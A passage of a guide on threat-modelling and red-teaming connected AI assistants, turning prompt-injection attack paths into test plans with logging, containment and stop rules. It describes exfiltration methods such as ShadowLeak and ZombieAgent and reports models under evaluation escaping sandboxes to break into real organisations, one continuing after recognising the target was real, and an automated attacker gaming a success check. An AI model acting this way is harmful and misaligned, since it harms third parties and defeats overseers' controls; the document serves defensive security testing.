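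Evidence can replace some of the guesses. Van hamme and colleagues want to use results from red-team benchmarks and operating logs, and a tester who has measured how often the agent follows planted text can use that rate for the influence objective. Testers can also use past incidents. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how researchers at MITRE, a US non-profit, mapped OpenClaw incidents to their catalogue of attacks on AI systems and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. A vector that uses such a technique deserves a higher rating, but agents are so new that a lack of incidents is weak evidence for a lower one.

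**Coarse scales.** *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) collects cases in which risk matrices rank risks illogically, and MATRA's grades can cause the same problem. Suppose a company defines Moderate as 10–50% for likelihood and a loss of $10,000–$100,000 for impact, with High above each range. A path with a 45% chance of a $90,000 loss has an expected loss of $40,500 and scores 4. A path with a 55% chance of a $12,000 loss has an expected loss of $6,600 but scores 6, so the company would test the smaller risk first.

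RISKEE, a tool still in development, puts real quantities into attack trees. This avoids the problem with grades such as "Moderate" when the quantities are known. For a new agent, an estimate of "45%" may be no better founded than "Moderate", though it looks more precise. It makes more sense to group paths by grade, then compare rough probabilities and losses for those near a boundary between groups.

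**Multiple moderate paths.** Within an objective, MATRA counts only the highest likelihood, so five Moderate vectors score the same as one. If each had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact. They suggest considering the full attack surface (all feasible vectors) as well as the easiest path. Doing so would show that the OpenClaw sandbox closed one exit, even though the score stayed at 9. They leave a formal method for combining paths to future work.

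The rule can also overestimate risk. If an attack has two objectives, each with an independent 50% chance of success, the attacker achieves both 25% of the time, but the rule gives the attack the same likelihood as a single objective. There's no reason to expect the rule's overestimates and underestimates to cancel out. The modeller should note the number of feasible vectors beside each score.

### Two paths of the office assistant

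In the first path, a stranger uses the enquiry form to get other customers' prices from the mailbox. In the second, an outsider's email leads the assistant to change a customer's delivery address. We assume that both attackers have little technical skill and that no filter checks what the assistant reads. As before, the assistant needs the employee's approval to send mail outside the company, but not to invite an outsider or update a record.

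| | Prices leak | Delivery address changes |
|---|---|---|
| Influence the assistant | High, through the enquiry form | High, through an email |
| Complete the attack | High by invitation, Moderate by email | High by record update |
| Likelihood | High | High |
| Impact | High | Moderate |
| Risk | 9 | 6 |

Planting the text takes little skill in either path, so the fit is High. Getting the prices out is harder because the text has to make the assistant search the mailbox and copy what it finds, so that fit is Moderate. Nothing blocks the invitation, so its residual likelihood is High, and fit and residual likelihood combine to High. The approval prompt reduces the email's residual likelihood to Moderate, and its result is Moderate. The rule takes the higher of the two. Changing an address requires only a plausible request, so its fit is High, and no control prevents it.

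The company can't take back leaked prices, so we rate the impact of that path High. Staff can correct an address and resend the goods at some cost, so we rate the impact of the second path Moderate.

Suppose the vendor adds an approval prompt for invitations to outsiders and another for record updates. The invitation falls to Moderate, and the leak's risk drops from 9 to 6. The record update stays at 6, because a High fit with a Moderate residual likelihood is still High. Restricting invitations to an approved list of guests would not reduce the leak's risk further, because the attacker could still try an email and hope the employee approves it.

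Removing the assistant's permission to update records would close the second path completely. The modeller should then delete the vector instead of rating its residual likelihood Low, because a Low likelihood and a High fit would give a Moderate rating in the table for an action that can't happen.

Before using the ranking, the modeller should change each doubtful rating by one grade and see whether the order changes. With both prompts in place, the two paths are tied at 6. If the company ships expensive goods that it could not recover from a false address, the impact of the second path becomes High and its risk rises to 9. The sales manager can confirm whether this is the case before testing starts.

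## Turning the threat model into a test plan

Each high-ranked path becomes a test case, which describes one attack precisely enough for another tester to repeat it. Every case has the same eight fields.

| Field | What the tester writes |
|---|---|
| Channel | Exactly where the planted text goes, down to the field of a form |
| Attacker's identity | Who the tester is imitating, and what that person could know |
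| User request | What the employee types, or the event that starts the agent if nobody types anything |
| Data at stake | The marked dummy records that the attack tries to steal or change |
| Sink | The action that would complete the attack |
| Defences switched on | Every filter, approval prompt and relevant setting, with the product version and date |
| Success condition | Something another person could check in an account or a log |
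| Runs | The number of attempts and wordings, and the clean runs for comparison |

The tester should fill in all eight before the first run, because a success condition written afterwards tends to fit whatever the agent did.

For the office assistant, the leaked prices and the changed delivery address become these two cases:

| Field | Case 1: prices leak | Case 2: delivery address changes |
|---|---|---|
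| Channel | The description field of the website's enquiry form | An email to the employee |
| Attacker's identity | A website visitor who knows only what the site shows | An outsider who knows one customer's name |
| User request | Prepare for a call with the new customer | Narrow: go through the morning's mail and set up any meetings that customers want. Broad: go through the morning's mail and deal with anything routine |
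| Data at stake | Three invented price offers to other customers, in the mailbox, each with its own marker | A dummy customer's delivery address |
| Sink | A calendar invitation to the visitor | An update to the customer's record |
| Defences switched on | Approval for mail and files going outside the company, but not for invitations | No approval for record updates |
| Success condition | A price marker appears in the visitor's test calendar | The record, opened through a separate login, shows the address from the email |
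| Runs | 30 with ten wordings, and 10 clean runs with an ordinary enquiry | The same numbers for each request |

The planted texts stay in a restricted file because many people will see the test plan. The plan only describes what the texts do. In case 1, for example, the enquiry presents putting other customers' prices in the invitation as a normal part of preparing for a call.

The attacker's identity limits what the planted text may contain. A website visitor doesn't know who the company's other customers are, so the enquiry can't name them. If the attack works only when the text includes inside knowledge, that result belongs in a separate case with a better-informed attacker.

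Case 2 has two requests because a broad request may authorise more than a narrow one. An employee who says "deal with anything routine" might want the assistant to update a customer's address. The email therefore comes from an email address that isn't in the customer's record, and staff who received such a request by telephone would refuse it.

The 15 combinations on the office assistant's first list would need 450 runs at 30 each. At five minutes a run, that is 37.5 hours, or most of a working week, before any clean runs or follow-up. The tester can save time by starting with influence probes on the mailbox, calendar and enquiry form, since each begins five of the 15 combinations. The tester then works through the full cases in order of rank, doing a few runs of each before completing any set of 30. An early success can show that a lower-ranked path should be tested sooner.

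Accidents fit the same format, with "none" as the attacker. To test whether the assistant mixes up customer records, the tester creates two with nearly identical names, asks the assistant to change one and checks whether the other has changed.

### The Wingman assessment

Straiker, which sells security testing for AI agents, used a similar approach on Wingman, a personal assistant from the software company Emergent. According to SiliconANGLE's *Emergent launches Wingman* (2026), Wingman launched publicly on 15 April 2026. People talk to it through WhatsApp, iMessage or Telegram and connect it to services such as Gmail, Google Calendar, Slack and GitHub. It can also start work without a request, on a schedule or when an email arrives.

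*Threat Modeling a Connected Agent* (Pidathala, 2026) describes the assessment, which Straiker carried out before the launch. Pidathala is Straiker's vice president of AI security research, and his team considered every integration in three roles. The last column applies these roles to the office assistant's calendar.

| Role | Question | The office assistant's calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Can an attacker's text reach the agent from this service? | Yes, in an invitation |
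| Sink | Can the agent use this service to disclose data, change something or start an outside action? | Yes, by inviting an outsider |
| Policy boundary | Should data from this source go to that destination, given what the user asked for? | A request to prepare for a call doesn't justify sending mailbox data to a stranger in an invitation |

The third question applies to pairs of integrations, so the work grows faster than it does for the first two. A product with 18 integrations has 18 × 18 = 324 possible flows, including those from a service back to itself. In the web version of the case study, Straiker uses a slightly different set of roles, treating each integration as an entry point for attacks, a store of sensitive data and a channel for acting on the outside world. Testers should combine the two lists, because Pidathala's table doesn't list the data store as a separate role.

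The team built two simulated organisations with realistic company data, live integrations and fictional outside attackers. The user requests were ordinary, such as checking an inbox, preparing for a meeting or catching up on overdue work before a holiday. The team put all the hostile text in material the agent might read while doing these tasks.

Pidathala reports that the team tested eight proof-of-concept exploits, using six techniques, against more than 18 connected integrations. The exploits covered seven categories of delivery channel:

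- email
- shared documents, including wiki pages and spreadsheets
- calendar invitations and meeting notes
- issue trackers and code repositories
- social media messages
- web pages and forms
- scheduled tasks, including material they would read later

He groups the attacks under six headings, which probably correspond to the six techniques.

| Attack pattern | What happens | Main control that Pidathala recommends |
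|---|---|---|
| Socially engineered content | The planted text resembles routine work, such as an audit checklist | Keep a record of where content came from, and decide outside the model what it may cause |
| Cross-connector pivoting | Text arrives through one integration, and the agent reads data from a second and writes it to a third | Rules on which data may go to which destination |
| Multi-hop trust laundering | A harmless-looking link leads to a page with the instructions | Treat the linked page as no more trustworthy than the item with the link |
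| Scheduled-task persistence | An injection creates or alters a recurring task | Confirm the task with the user and check it again at each run |
| Obfuscation and browser-mediated exfiltration | Encoded data leaves through web forms or fake checking tools | Limit what the agent may enter on untrusted sites |
| Destructive and integrity-focused actions | The agent deletes content, grants access or runs untrusted code | User confirmation, and a sandbox for code |

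The most effective attacks looked like ordinary business tasks, such as marketing handovers and customer-database clean-ups. Pidathala concludes that a model told to ignore suspicious content still can't reliably distinguish a hostile checklist from a real one. He advises vendors to treat the model's output as a proposal, which a separate control layer then allows, refuses or passes to the user. This also helps testers, who can test the layer separately from the model.

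The published results provide little evidence about Wingman's security. Pidathala gives no success rates and doesn't say how many times the team ran each exploit. "More than 18 integrations" also doesn't mean that the team attacked each one thoroughly. If all 18 could deliver text, hold data and send it out, there would be 18 × 18 × 18 = 5,832 combinations, and eight exploits can cover only a few of them. Each published exploit began with a single user request, so none began when an incoming email woke the agent.

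Straiker's accounts are also hard to reconcile. The PDF of its case study, *Red-Teaming Wingman Before a Single User Touched It*, claims that Wingman's defences "held up against each class" of attack, but Pidathala counts eight exploits. Some exploits may have worked at first and failed after Emergent fixed the product. The case study mentions confirmed findings and controls that Emergent strengthened before launch, and Emergent's engineering leader, Rahul Asati, says the testing made the product stronger. Alternatively, all eight may have been attempts that the defences stopped. Straiker reports no retest that would settle the question. The PDF's claim also covers only four of Pidathala's six patterns, omitting destructive actions and socially engineered content as separate classes. Straiker refers readers to a companion post by Emergent for the design of Wingman's defences.

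Straiker's wider statistics need similar care. Its *36% of Successful AI Coding Agent Attacks End in Remote Code Execution* (2026) reports that 91% of successful attacks on workplace assistants and browser agents ended in silent data theft. This is a share of successful attacks, so it doesn't show how often attacks succeed. The company found more than 1,700 successful exploits across "thousands" of scenarios. If each scenario produced at most one exploit, the success rate would be about 85% for 2,000 scenarios and about 19% for 9,000.

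### Scoring by side effects

Pidathala's team scored each attack by its side effects in the connected accounts, not by what the model wrote. They counted a prompt injection as relevant to security if it caused an unauthorised effect, such as stolen data, a changed permission, a public post or a new recurring task.

For the office assistant, each run gets one of four results, based on the earlier distinction between exposure, influence and harm.

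| Result | Evidence in case 1 |
|---|---|
| Not delivered | The enquiry never entered the model's input |
| No influence | The assistant read the enquiry, but its actions match those in the clean runs |
| Influenced, then stopped | The assistant looked up other customers' prices, but none reached the visitor |
| Completed | A price marker reached the visitor's calendar |

The tester should record what stopped an attack, because an error in the calendar service may disappear the next day, while a rule against inviting strangers should still be there. The tester should also keep recording after a block. When OpenAI's Safe Url blocks an outgoing transfer, it tells the agent to find another way to complete the user's request, and the agent might leak the data by a different route later in the same run.

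The success condition has to specify where stolen data would arrive, which may not be a server the tester controls. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes a flaw in a commercial mail assistant. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, a planted email made the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other messages to the attacker's Google Form. This worked because the product allowed images from Google's document site, and a form on that site would save data contained in an image address. A tester who checked only their own server's log would have missed the stolen mail, which was in the form's responses. Superhuman has fixed the flaw.

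Harmful answers, such as false bank details stated as fact, don't change any account, so they need a different success condition, based on the answer itself. For example, an attack could count as successful if the agent gives the false details without naming the email they came from.

### The test environment

Two simulated organisations are useful because many defences work differently for colleagues and outsiders. For example, an approval prompt for outside recipients never appears if all test messages stay within one company. For the office assistant, the first organisation should include an employee and a colleague, and the second should include the website visitor and the other attackers. Both should use domains that the team has registered.

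Each dummy record needs a marker unique to its store and test run. If a price from one of these records appears in the visitor's calendar on Thursday, testers can use the marker to tell whether it came from Thursday's test or from a recurring task left behind by an earlier run.

The tester restores the accounts to the same starting state before every run. This includes deleting new calendar events, scheduled tasks and saved memories, and withdrawing any access the agent granted.

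Pidathala recommends logging the whole chain from the prompt to the final effect. Each type of log answers a different question about case 1.

| What to log | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The prompt and every item the agent retrieved | Did the enquiry reach the model? |
| The origin of each item | Did the software still treat the enquiry as a stranger's text after the assistant summarised it? |
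| Proposed tool requests | Did the assistant try to find other customers' prices? |
| Policy decisions, confirmations and refusals | What stopped the attack, if anything did? |
| Final effects | Did a price reach the visitor? |

Automated runs need a rule for approval prompts because no employee is present to answer them. Approving every prompt assumes that employees would never stop an attack at that point, and refusing every prompt assumes that they always would. The tester should save the exact prompt, record that the attack reached it, and study separately whether employees would notice the problem.

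### Permission from the outside services

The agent's vendor can authorise attacks on its own product, but the office assistant also uses a mail provider, a calendar service and a database company. The testers need permission from these companies too, or must stay within their published testing rules. The written agreement with the vendor should list the accounts and dates it covers, the techniques the testers may use, and a contact who can answer questions during the test.

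An outside service may suspend an account even when the agent's owner has invited the attacks. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes the challenge behind the 6,000 failed attempts mentioned earlier. Fernando Irarrázaval planted a secret in a test installation of OpenClaw and asked the public to extract it by email. The challenge had a clear success condition and risked only a dummy secret, but Google suspended the account because of the amount of incoming mail. The model also cost him $500 to run.

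A suspension can distort the results, because emails that no longer arrive look like failed attacks. Sixty planted emails for case 2 are unlikely to attract attention, but an automated attacker could send thousands. The tester should agree a limit with the mail provider or use the team's own mail server.

### Tests that reached real organisations

Permission to test covers only the systems that people expect the test to touch. In July 2026, two AI companies disclosed that models under evaluation had broken into the systems of real organisations.

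On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw and had then broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The announcement led Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations in six of those runs.

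The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they attack a fictional network to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told them in the prompt that they had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left the models with a live connection.

In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real website's domain. When Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the simulated company, it found the real one and took login credentials. It also gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.

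In another run, Mythos 5 published a hostile software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, to get a fictional company to install it. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model then stole and used that company's credentials.

In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after realising that the target was real. Opus 4.7 had also recognised in all four runs that its target was real, but continued. Anthropic warns against reading too much into three isolated incidents, though it notes that the newest model behaved best. A test plan shouldn't depend on the agent to notice that something has gone wrong.

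The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find it until late July. The two organisations it had reached hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic concedes that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped. It also thinks the model would probably not have gone online if the prompt had stated which systems were in scope.

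OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach in July. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an internal team saw models reaching the internet from their sandbox. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

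Unlike these models, which were told to attack something, the office assistant is only told to help with mail and meetings. However, it can't complete the attacks without mail or web access, so its test needs live connections, which the capture-the-flag exercises were supposed to lack.

### Outbound limits and stop rules

The plan should therefore include outbound limits from the start, and something other than the model should enforce them. Anthropic's engineers call this approach containment. It uses sandboxes and controls on outgoing traffic to restrict what an agent can do. Anthropic also admits that many of its most surprising security failures occurred in containment, so the limits need their own test.

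A team that runs the office assistant on its own test servers can block every destination except the services in the plan. If the assistant runs on the vendor's servers, the team can't do this alone, but it can still block mail to addresses outside the two test organisations and limit the address book to test accounts. All the planted links should lead to domains the team owns, because a domain based on a made-up company name may already belong to someone else.

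Before the first attack, the tester asks the assistant to write to an address that the team owns but the plan doesn't include. If the message arrives, the limit on where the assistant can send messages doesn't work. The tester should repeat the check with an invitation and a request to a web address, because each may leave by a different route.

A stop rule states what ends the test and who can end it. For the office assistant, the team should stop if:

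- the assistant contacts an address that isn't in the plan
- real personal data appears in a log
- a marker turns up somewhere the plan doesn't mention
- nobody can explain an action within a set time, such as ten minutes

The person watching should be able to stop the runs without asking permission. OpenAI's responders investigated their alert before deciding whether to stop. It is safer to stop first and restart only after someone has found the cause. A false alarm would delay the office assistant's testers by only a few minutes.

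Stopping a test must also cover work the agent would do later. Closing the chat window doesn't cancel a weekly task or stop sharing a file, so the team has to delete the task, withdraw access to the file and disconnect the test accounts. The plan should list whom to tell at each outside service, because those people may not know that anything has happened.

### Testing with only a user account

An outside researcher can use the same fields but will know less about some of them. Under "defences switched on", they can list the visible settings and prompts and mark anything else as inferred. The success condition has to be visible from accounts they own. Both cases here meet that requirement, provided the researcher can set up a test customer database, because the visitor's calendar and the customer record show an outsider the same evidence the vendor would see.

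Without the logs, the first three of the four results can look the same, and the researcher should then record them together as "no visible effect".

An outside tester also may not know when the product changes. If the tester does all the clean runs on Monday and all the attacks on Tuesday, an overnight update could explain any difference between them. It is better to alternate the two, and to begin and end each day with a harmless probe that is known to work. If the probe stops working, the tester shouldn't combine results from before and after that point into one percentage.

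A hostile test comment on a public forum could influence the agent of anyone who asks for a summary of the discussion. The researcher should instead use a private page or a forum set up for the test, and take it down as soon as the runs are finished.

Outsiders can also test with permission by entering public competitions. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for people who defeat the safeguards of leading companies' models. If the tasks resemble those in Gray Swan's earlier competition, they will test the models more than complete products with their own integrations and approval prompts.

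### What bounty programmes accept

Bounty programmes pay outsiders to report flaws, and their rules determine which results a vendor will treat as a problem. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, introduced in March 2026, accepts a third-party prompt injection if the attacker's text reliably takes control of a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. The behaviour must be reproducible at least half the time. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, researchers must use their own test accounts as the victims' accounts and must not put anyone's real account at risk.

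Under the 50% rule, the vendor doesn't have to investigate attacks that worked once by chance, but the rule also excludes some serious attacks. An email that succeeds one time in five doesn't meet the rule, even though an attacker can send it to a hundred employees. A researcher with a result near the threshold should do more runs before reporting it, because 10 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 70%.

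A finding that doesn't meet one programme's definition may still qualify for another. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* explains that OpenAI's safety programme is open to issues that don't count as security vulnerabilities. OpenAI may also move a report between this programme and its older security programme.

Google bases its AI bug bounty rewards on the effect of the attack. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* describes the top category as attacks that alter a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact". According to SecurityWeek, when the programme began in October 2025, the basic reward was up to $20,000 for such an attack on a flagship product and up to $15,000 for the theft of sensitive data.

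If the office assistant were a flagship product under Google's scheme, reporting the changed delivery address could earn a larger bounty than reporting the leaked prices. The company's own ranking put the price leak higher, with a risk of 9 against 6 for the address change. A bounty table applies to all of a vendor's customers, so it can't reflect how much a price leak would harm one of them. Researchers who choose targets by reward may neglect paths that matter more to a particular company. Both programmes' rules may have changed since they began, so a tester should read the current versions before starting and again before reporting.

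### Regression tests

A regression test checks that an old fault hasn't returned. Pidathala advises vendors to turn every confirmed attack into a test they can replay, because a later change to the model, its instructions, a tool or a policy could make the attack work again. The test case already contains most of what the replay needs, so the tester adds only the planted texts, a copy of the accounts' starting state and the result the vendor now expects.

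Suppose case 1 succeeded in 12 of 30 runs, and the vendor then required approval for invitations to outsiders. Two regression tests follow from this:

1. The first leaves out the model. A script sends the control layer a request to invite an outsider and checks that the layer asks for approval. If the layer is ordinary code, the answer should be the same every time, so one run is enough, and the vendor can repeat it with every release.
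2. The second repeats the whole attack with the model. Its results vary, so it again needs 30 runs. The vendor might run it when the model, the instructions or a tool changes.

Both are necessary because they find different faults. The first would catch the fault if a developer removed the approval rule by mistake. It would miss a new tool that bypasses the control layer to send invitations, but the second might catch it.

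The vendor should also check that the employee can still invite a real customer. If the vendor had disabled invitations, the assistant would pass both security tests but be less useful. The clean runs from case 1 provide part of this check if some of them include a meeting the employee asked for.

A regression test can pass for the wrong reason. The website's form may have a new length limit that cuts off the planted text, or a filter may recognise only the ten original wordings. The tester should confirm in each run that the enquiry arrived in full, and add new wordings from time to time, by hand or with an automated attacker. OpenAI continuously looks for new attacks so that it can find and patch gaps in its defences.

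An outside researcher can repeat only the full attack, because they can't access the control layer. Repeating it is still worthwhile after the vendor announces a fix. Simply by rerunning its original test later, Brave found that the first fix to Comet was incomplete.

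## The case for modelling first, and the objections

A team that follows the method described so far may spend several days on diagrams, matrices and ratings before it attacks anything. It could spend those days attacking the product instead. The case for modelling first is a short argument:

1. A connected agent has more possible attack paths than a team can test.
2. The harm an attack can do depends on what the agent can reach and do, not on how the attacker words the planted text.
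3. A team that chooses its paths first will therefore find the serious flaws sooner.

### More paths than tests

Arithmetic supports the first premise. The office assistant has only five integrations but 100 combinations of channel, store and sink. Testing even the 15 combinations on the first list by hand would take most of a working week. These figures are for one kind of user request and one version of the product.

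Published research covers few of the possible attack paths. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a 2025 attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that gathers material for a report. The researchers demonstrated the attack only through Gmail. They argue, plausibly, that it would also work through 12 other services that could deliver hostile text, including Dropbox, Teams and GitHub.

The premise depends on what a test costs, and automation has made tests much cheaper.

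### Wording and harm

In ShadowLeak, a user connected a mailbox to an agent and asked it to research the day's emails. One email, from an attacker, contained hidden instructions. The agent followed these instructions, took an employee's name and address from another email, put them in a URL on the attacker's server and opened the URL.

Radware's researchers first asked plainly for the data, then presented the transfer as something the user had requested, and the agent refused both times. They made progress after asking the agent about its tools and learning that it could open web addresses directly. After more rewording, the attack worked every time in repeated tests, though Radware doesn't say how many it ran. The attack that OpenAI says worked half the time began with the same user request, so the success rate may have varied with the version of the email.

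Every version targeted the same kind of data. The wording affected whether the data leaked, while the mailbox and the web tool determined how bad a leak could be. OpenAI's Safe Url relies on the same distinction, because it limits what a manipulated agent can send out.

The ranking also needs a likelihood rating, because an attack's success still depends on its wording. Radware found it fairly easy to convince the model that the task was legitimate, but hard to get the agent to carry out a suspicious action. If dangerous actions are generally harder to trigger, the paths with the worst effects will often need the most attempts. A team that ranked paths only by what the agent could reach might spend its first week on attacks that rarely work.

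### Whether choosing first finds flaws sooner

The evidence for modelling first is thin. Trail of Bits' threat model led the team to the Comet tools it then exploited, and Radware's breakthrough came when it shifted its attention from the wording of its attack to the agent's tools. Both accounts come from teams that succeeded, and neither shows how long the work would have taken in a different order. Radware's account also supports the case against modelling first, because the team learned about the web tool while attacking.

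No published experiment appears to compare teams that model threats first with teams that attack first. The related paper *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) uses past exercises and controlled simulations to study the instructions that red teams receive, but instructions are only part of what a threat model provides.

A fair comparison would give several teams of similar skill the same products and the same total hours, including modelling time. Reviewers who didn't know which method a team had used would rate the severity of its findings, and the experimenters would compare how much each group had found by the end of each day. Until someone runs such an experiment, the conclusion rests on the two premises and a few case reports.

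### Automated attackers

The most practical objection is that software can now try hundreds of attacks unattended, so a team could attack first and use the results to find the product's weaknesses. Three projects from 2026 show how far this works.

*Building an Indirect Prompt Injection Workflow* (Guy, 2026), published by the security company SpecterOps in June, describes automated attacks on an agent that Guy had built. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could search a Notion knowledge base, run system commands and fetch web pages. Guy planted text in one Notion page and always asked the same question, which reliably made the agent read that page. Each attempt took two to three minutes by hand. He then had OpenAI's Codex write the planted texts, run the tests, study the log and write better texts.

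The attacks progressed in stages, from making the agent repeat a word to making it send data to a server. In one run, Codex made 440 attempts in two to three hours and completed the last stage. More than half of those attempts went into getting the agent to make any outbound request.

Guy had to correct the process along the way. At one stage, the agent was supposed to run a command that prints the current user's name, and he counted a test as successful if the name appeared in the answer. Codex started writing the name into the planted text, so the agent could display it without running the command. Guy then made the check stricter. He also watched for batches of nearly identical texts.

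*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) gives its attacking agent more choice. The platform simulates more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. The attacking agent receives a malicious goal and a program that checks whether the target has carried it out. The attacker writes the planted text, chooses where to put it, and revises the attack after each failure. If the target never read a planted email, for example, the attacker may plant the text in a tool description instead.

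The researchers developed the attacks against a stand-in agent and then replayed them on eight combinations of agent software and model. Almost all the agents refused when the researchers typed the malicious goals in directly, but the developed attacks worked much more often. Attacks that came from a third party had the lowest success rate against OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 (17.7% of tasks) and the highest against Google's agent software with Gemini 3 Pro (55.7%). The paper's text calls Claude Code the most robust, at 25.2%, but the results table shows a lower figure for OpenClaw with GPT-5.5.

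Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, published by Microsoft Research in September, concentrate on choosing what to test next. One model writes a test, the target responds, and another model judges the result. After trying each of 12 risk categories once, the system mostly chooses by Thompson sampling, a method for dividing effort between promising options and little-tested ones. For each category, it draws a random number from this distribution:

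Beta(failures + 1, passes + 1)

It then tests the category with the highest number. A failure means the target behaved unsafely. A category with 12 failures in 20 tests draws 13/22 on average, or about 59%. A category with no failures in 20 tests averages about 5%. An untested category averages 50%, so it still has a good chance of being selected. In a 99-round example, the 12 opening rounds produced no failures. Of the remaining 87 rounds, 58 went to the two weakest categories.

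CART found more failures than a replay of fixed test prompts for every target that had a baseline. The gap was widest for agents with tools, where replay found almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues compared adaptive testing with fixed testing, so the result doesn't show whether a team should model threats first. They also give no confidence intervals. The measured failure rate depended on which models wrote and judged the tests, ranging from 8.1% to 77.0% with Kimi K2.6 as the target throughout.

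The selection rule also counts failures without weighting them by severity, so a minor flaw that appears in half of tests will attract more attention than a disastrous one that appears in one test out of 20.

In all three projects, people had already made many of the decisions that a threat model records:

| Project | Channels that people supplied | Goals that people supplied | Success conditions that people supplied | What the software chose |
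|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guy | One Notion page | A series of stages ending in data theft | A marker, encoded text or an outward request | The wording and format |
| DTap | Set places for planted text in each simulated service | Malicious goals based on laws, company policies and common uses | A program for each task that checks the simulated accounts | The wording, the place and combinations of places |
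| CART | Simulated tools with fixed responses | Risk categories and 4,090 starting cases | A scoring guide for the judging model, and planted markers | The category, the strategy and the wording |

This preparation can take far longer than the attacks. DTap took about 16,000 hours of work by 17 specialists over 20 months, including building the platform. Even *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), which trains an attacker to pursue goals it has not seen before, assumes someone will supply a way to judge each one. Zhang and colleagues write that using CART outside a sandbox would require "environment-specific threat modelling".

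Stronger support for attacking first comes from fuzzing, in which software feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that the fuzzer AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown flaws in 20 open-source agents, with no false alarms. This did not require a threat model of each agent. However, AgentFuzz looks for known kinds of flaw, in which untrusted input from a source reaches a dangerous operation, or sink, such as a database command. Its design therefore already contains a general model of sources and sinks. It also uses information from inside the program, which an outsider testing a commercial agent rarely has.

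Fast automated tests do weaken the first premise for small products. At Guy's pace, 30 attempts at each of the office assistant's 100 combinations would take about 14 to 20 hours without supervision. A team with such automation could skip most of the pruning and ranking. It would still have to list the channels, stores and sinks, because the team has to tell the software where to put the text and how to recognise success.

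Thirty attempts may also be too few, since Guy's run needed 440 for one path. At two to three hours per path, the office assistant's full matrix would take 200 to 300 hours. A product with 18 fully capable integrations has 5,832 combinations, which would take more than 11,000 hours. Running tests in parallel would shorten the wait, but someone would still have to set up the accounts and pay for the models, so ranking remains worthwhile for a product of that size.

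### Paths the modeller did not think of

A threat model contains only the threats its author thought of, as MATRA concedes about its attack trees. Automated attackers have the same limit when people choose their channels and goals. People also chose the channels and goals for AgentRedBench and the Gray Swan competition.

DTap shows how serious an omission from a threat model could be. Some agents load skills, which are packaged instructions for a particular kind of task. With GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's agent software, attacks planted in skills succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 22.2% for attacks planted in the surrounding services, such as email. An attacker first has to get a hostile skill into the agent, which is harder than sending an email, but a modeller who listed only messages and documents would have left out the channel where attacks succeeded most often.

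ShadowLeak used a sink that a modeller could easily have missed. In earlier attacks such as EchoLeak, data left through an image that the user's software loaded. In ShadowLeak, the Deep Research agent sent the data in a request from OpenAI's servers, so the user saw nothing and a company's network monitoring could not detect the leak. A threat model based only on the earlier cases would have covered images in the chat window but not this request.

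**Reserving time for unplanned attacks** is one remedy. For the office assistant, one day in five might go to testers who have the product but have not seen the ranked list. That share is only a starting point, as no study shows what works best. Even without seeing the list, testers from the same team may share the modeller's blind spots. Outsiders are more likely to try something different, but they cost more and take time to learn the product. Unplanned testing also tends to find whatever breaks easily, which may not be what matters most to the company.

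**Feeding results back into the model** makes an unexpected finding more useful. If a tester discovers that the office assistant has another way to send data out, the modeller should pair that sink with every channel and store. This can lead to tests of other paths that the tester never considered.

This reply works only for attacks that someone has tried, because an untested path produces no result to feed back. A failed test can also make the threat model worse if the modeller lowers the path's rating too soon. Radware's first two attempts failed on a path that later worked every time.

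### A fix that left the path open

The remaining objection is that vendors add integrations and change models faster than anyone revises a threat model. Radware's second attack on ChatGPT is a good test of that objection.

OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in early August 2025. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI responded to the earlier attacks by stopping ChatGPT from altering the web addresses it was given, so it could no longer add private data to them. On 26 September, Radware reported a way around this. The attacker supplied a set of complete addresses, and the order in which ChatGPT opened them spelled out the data.

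The path was otherwise the same. A stranger's email reached the agent, the agent found private data in the mailbox, and web requests carried the data out. OpenAI had blocked one way of using those requests, but the wider path stayed open. It fixed the second flaw in December, and Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* dates Radware's public report to 8 January 2026.

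A safeguard for ChatGPT's saved memory had a similar gap. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using memory after a connector in the same conversation, but Radware found that it could still use memory first and then a connector. If a user uploaded a hostile file, its instructions could enter memory and make ChatGPT read the attacker's email before answering later questions. Radware also showed that an attacker could cause harmful advice by altering a user's stored medical history, without needing a way to send data out.

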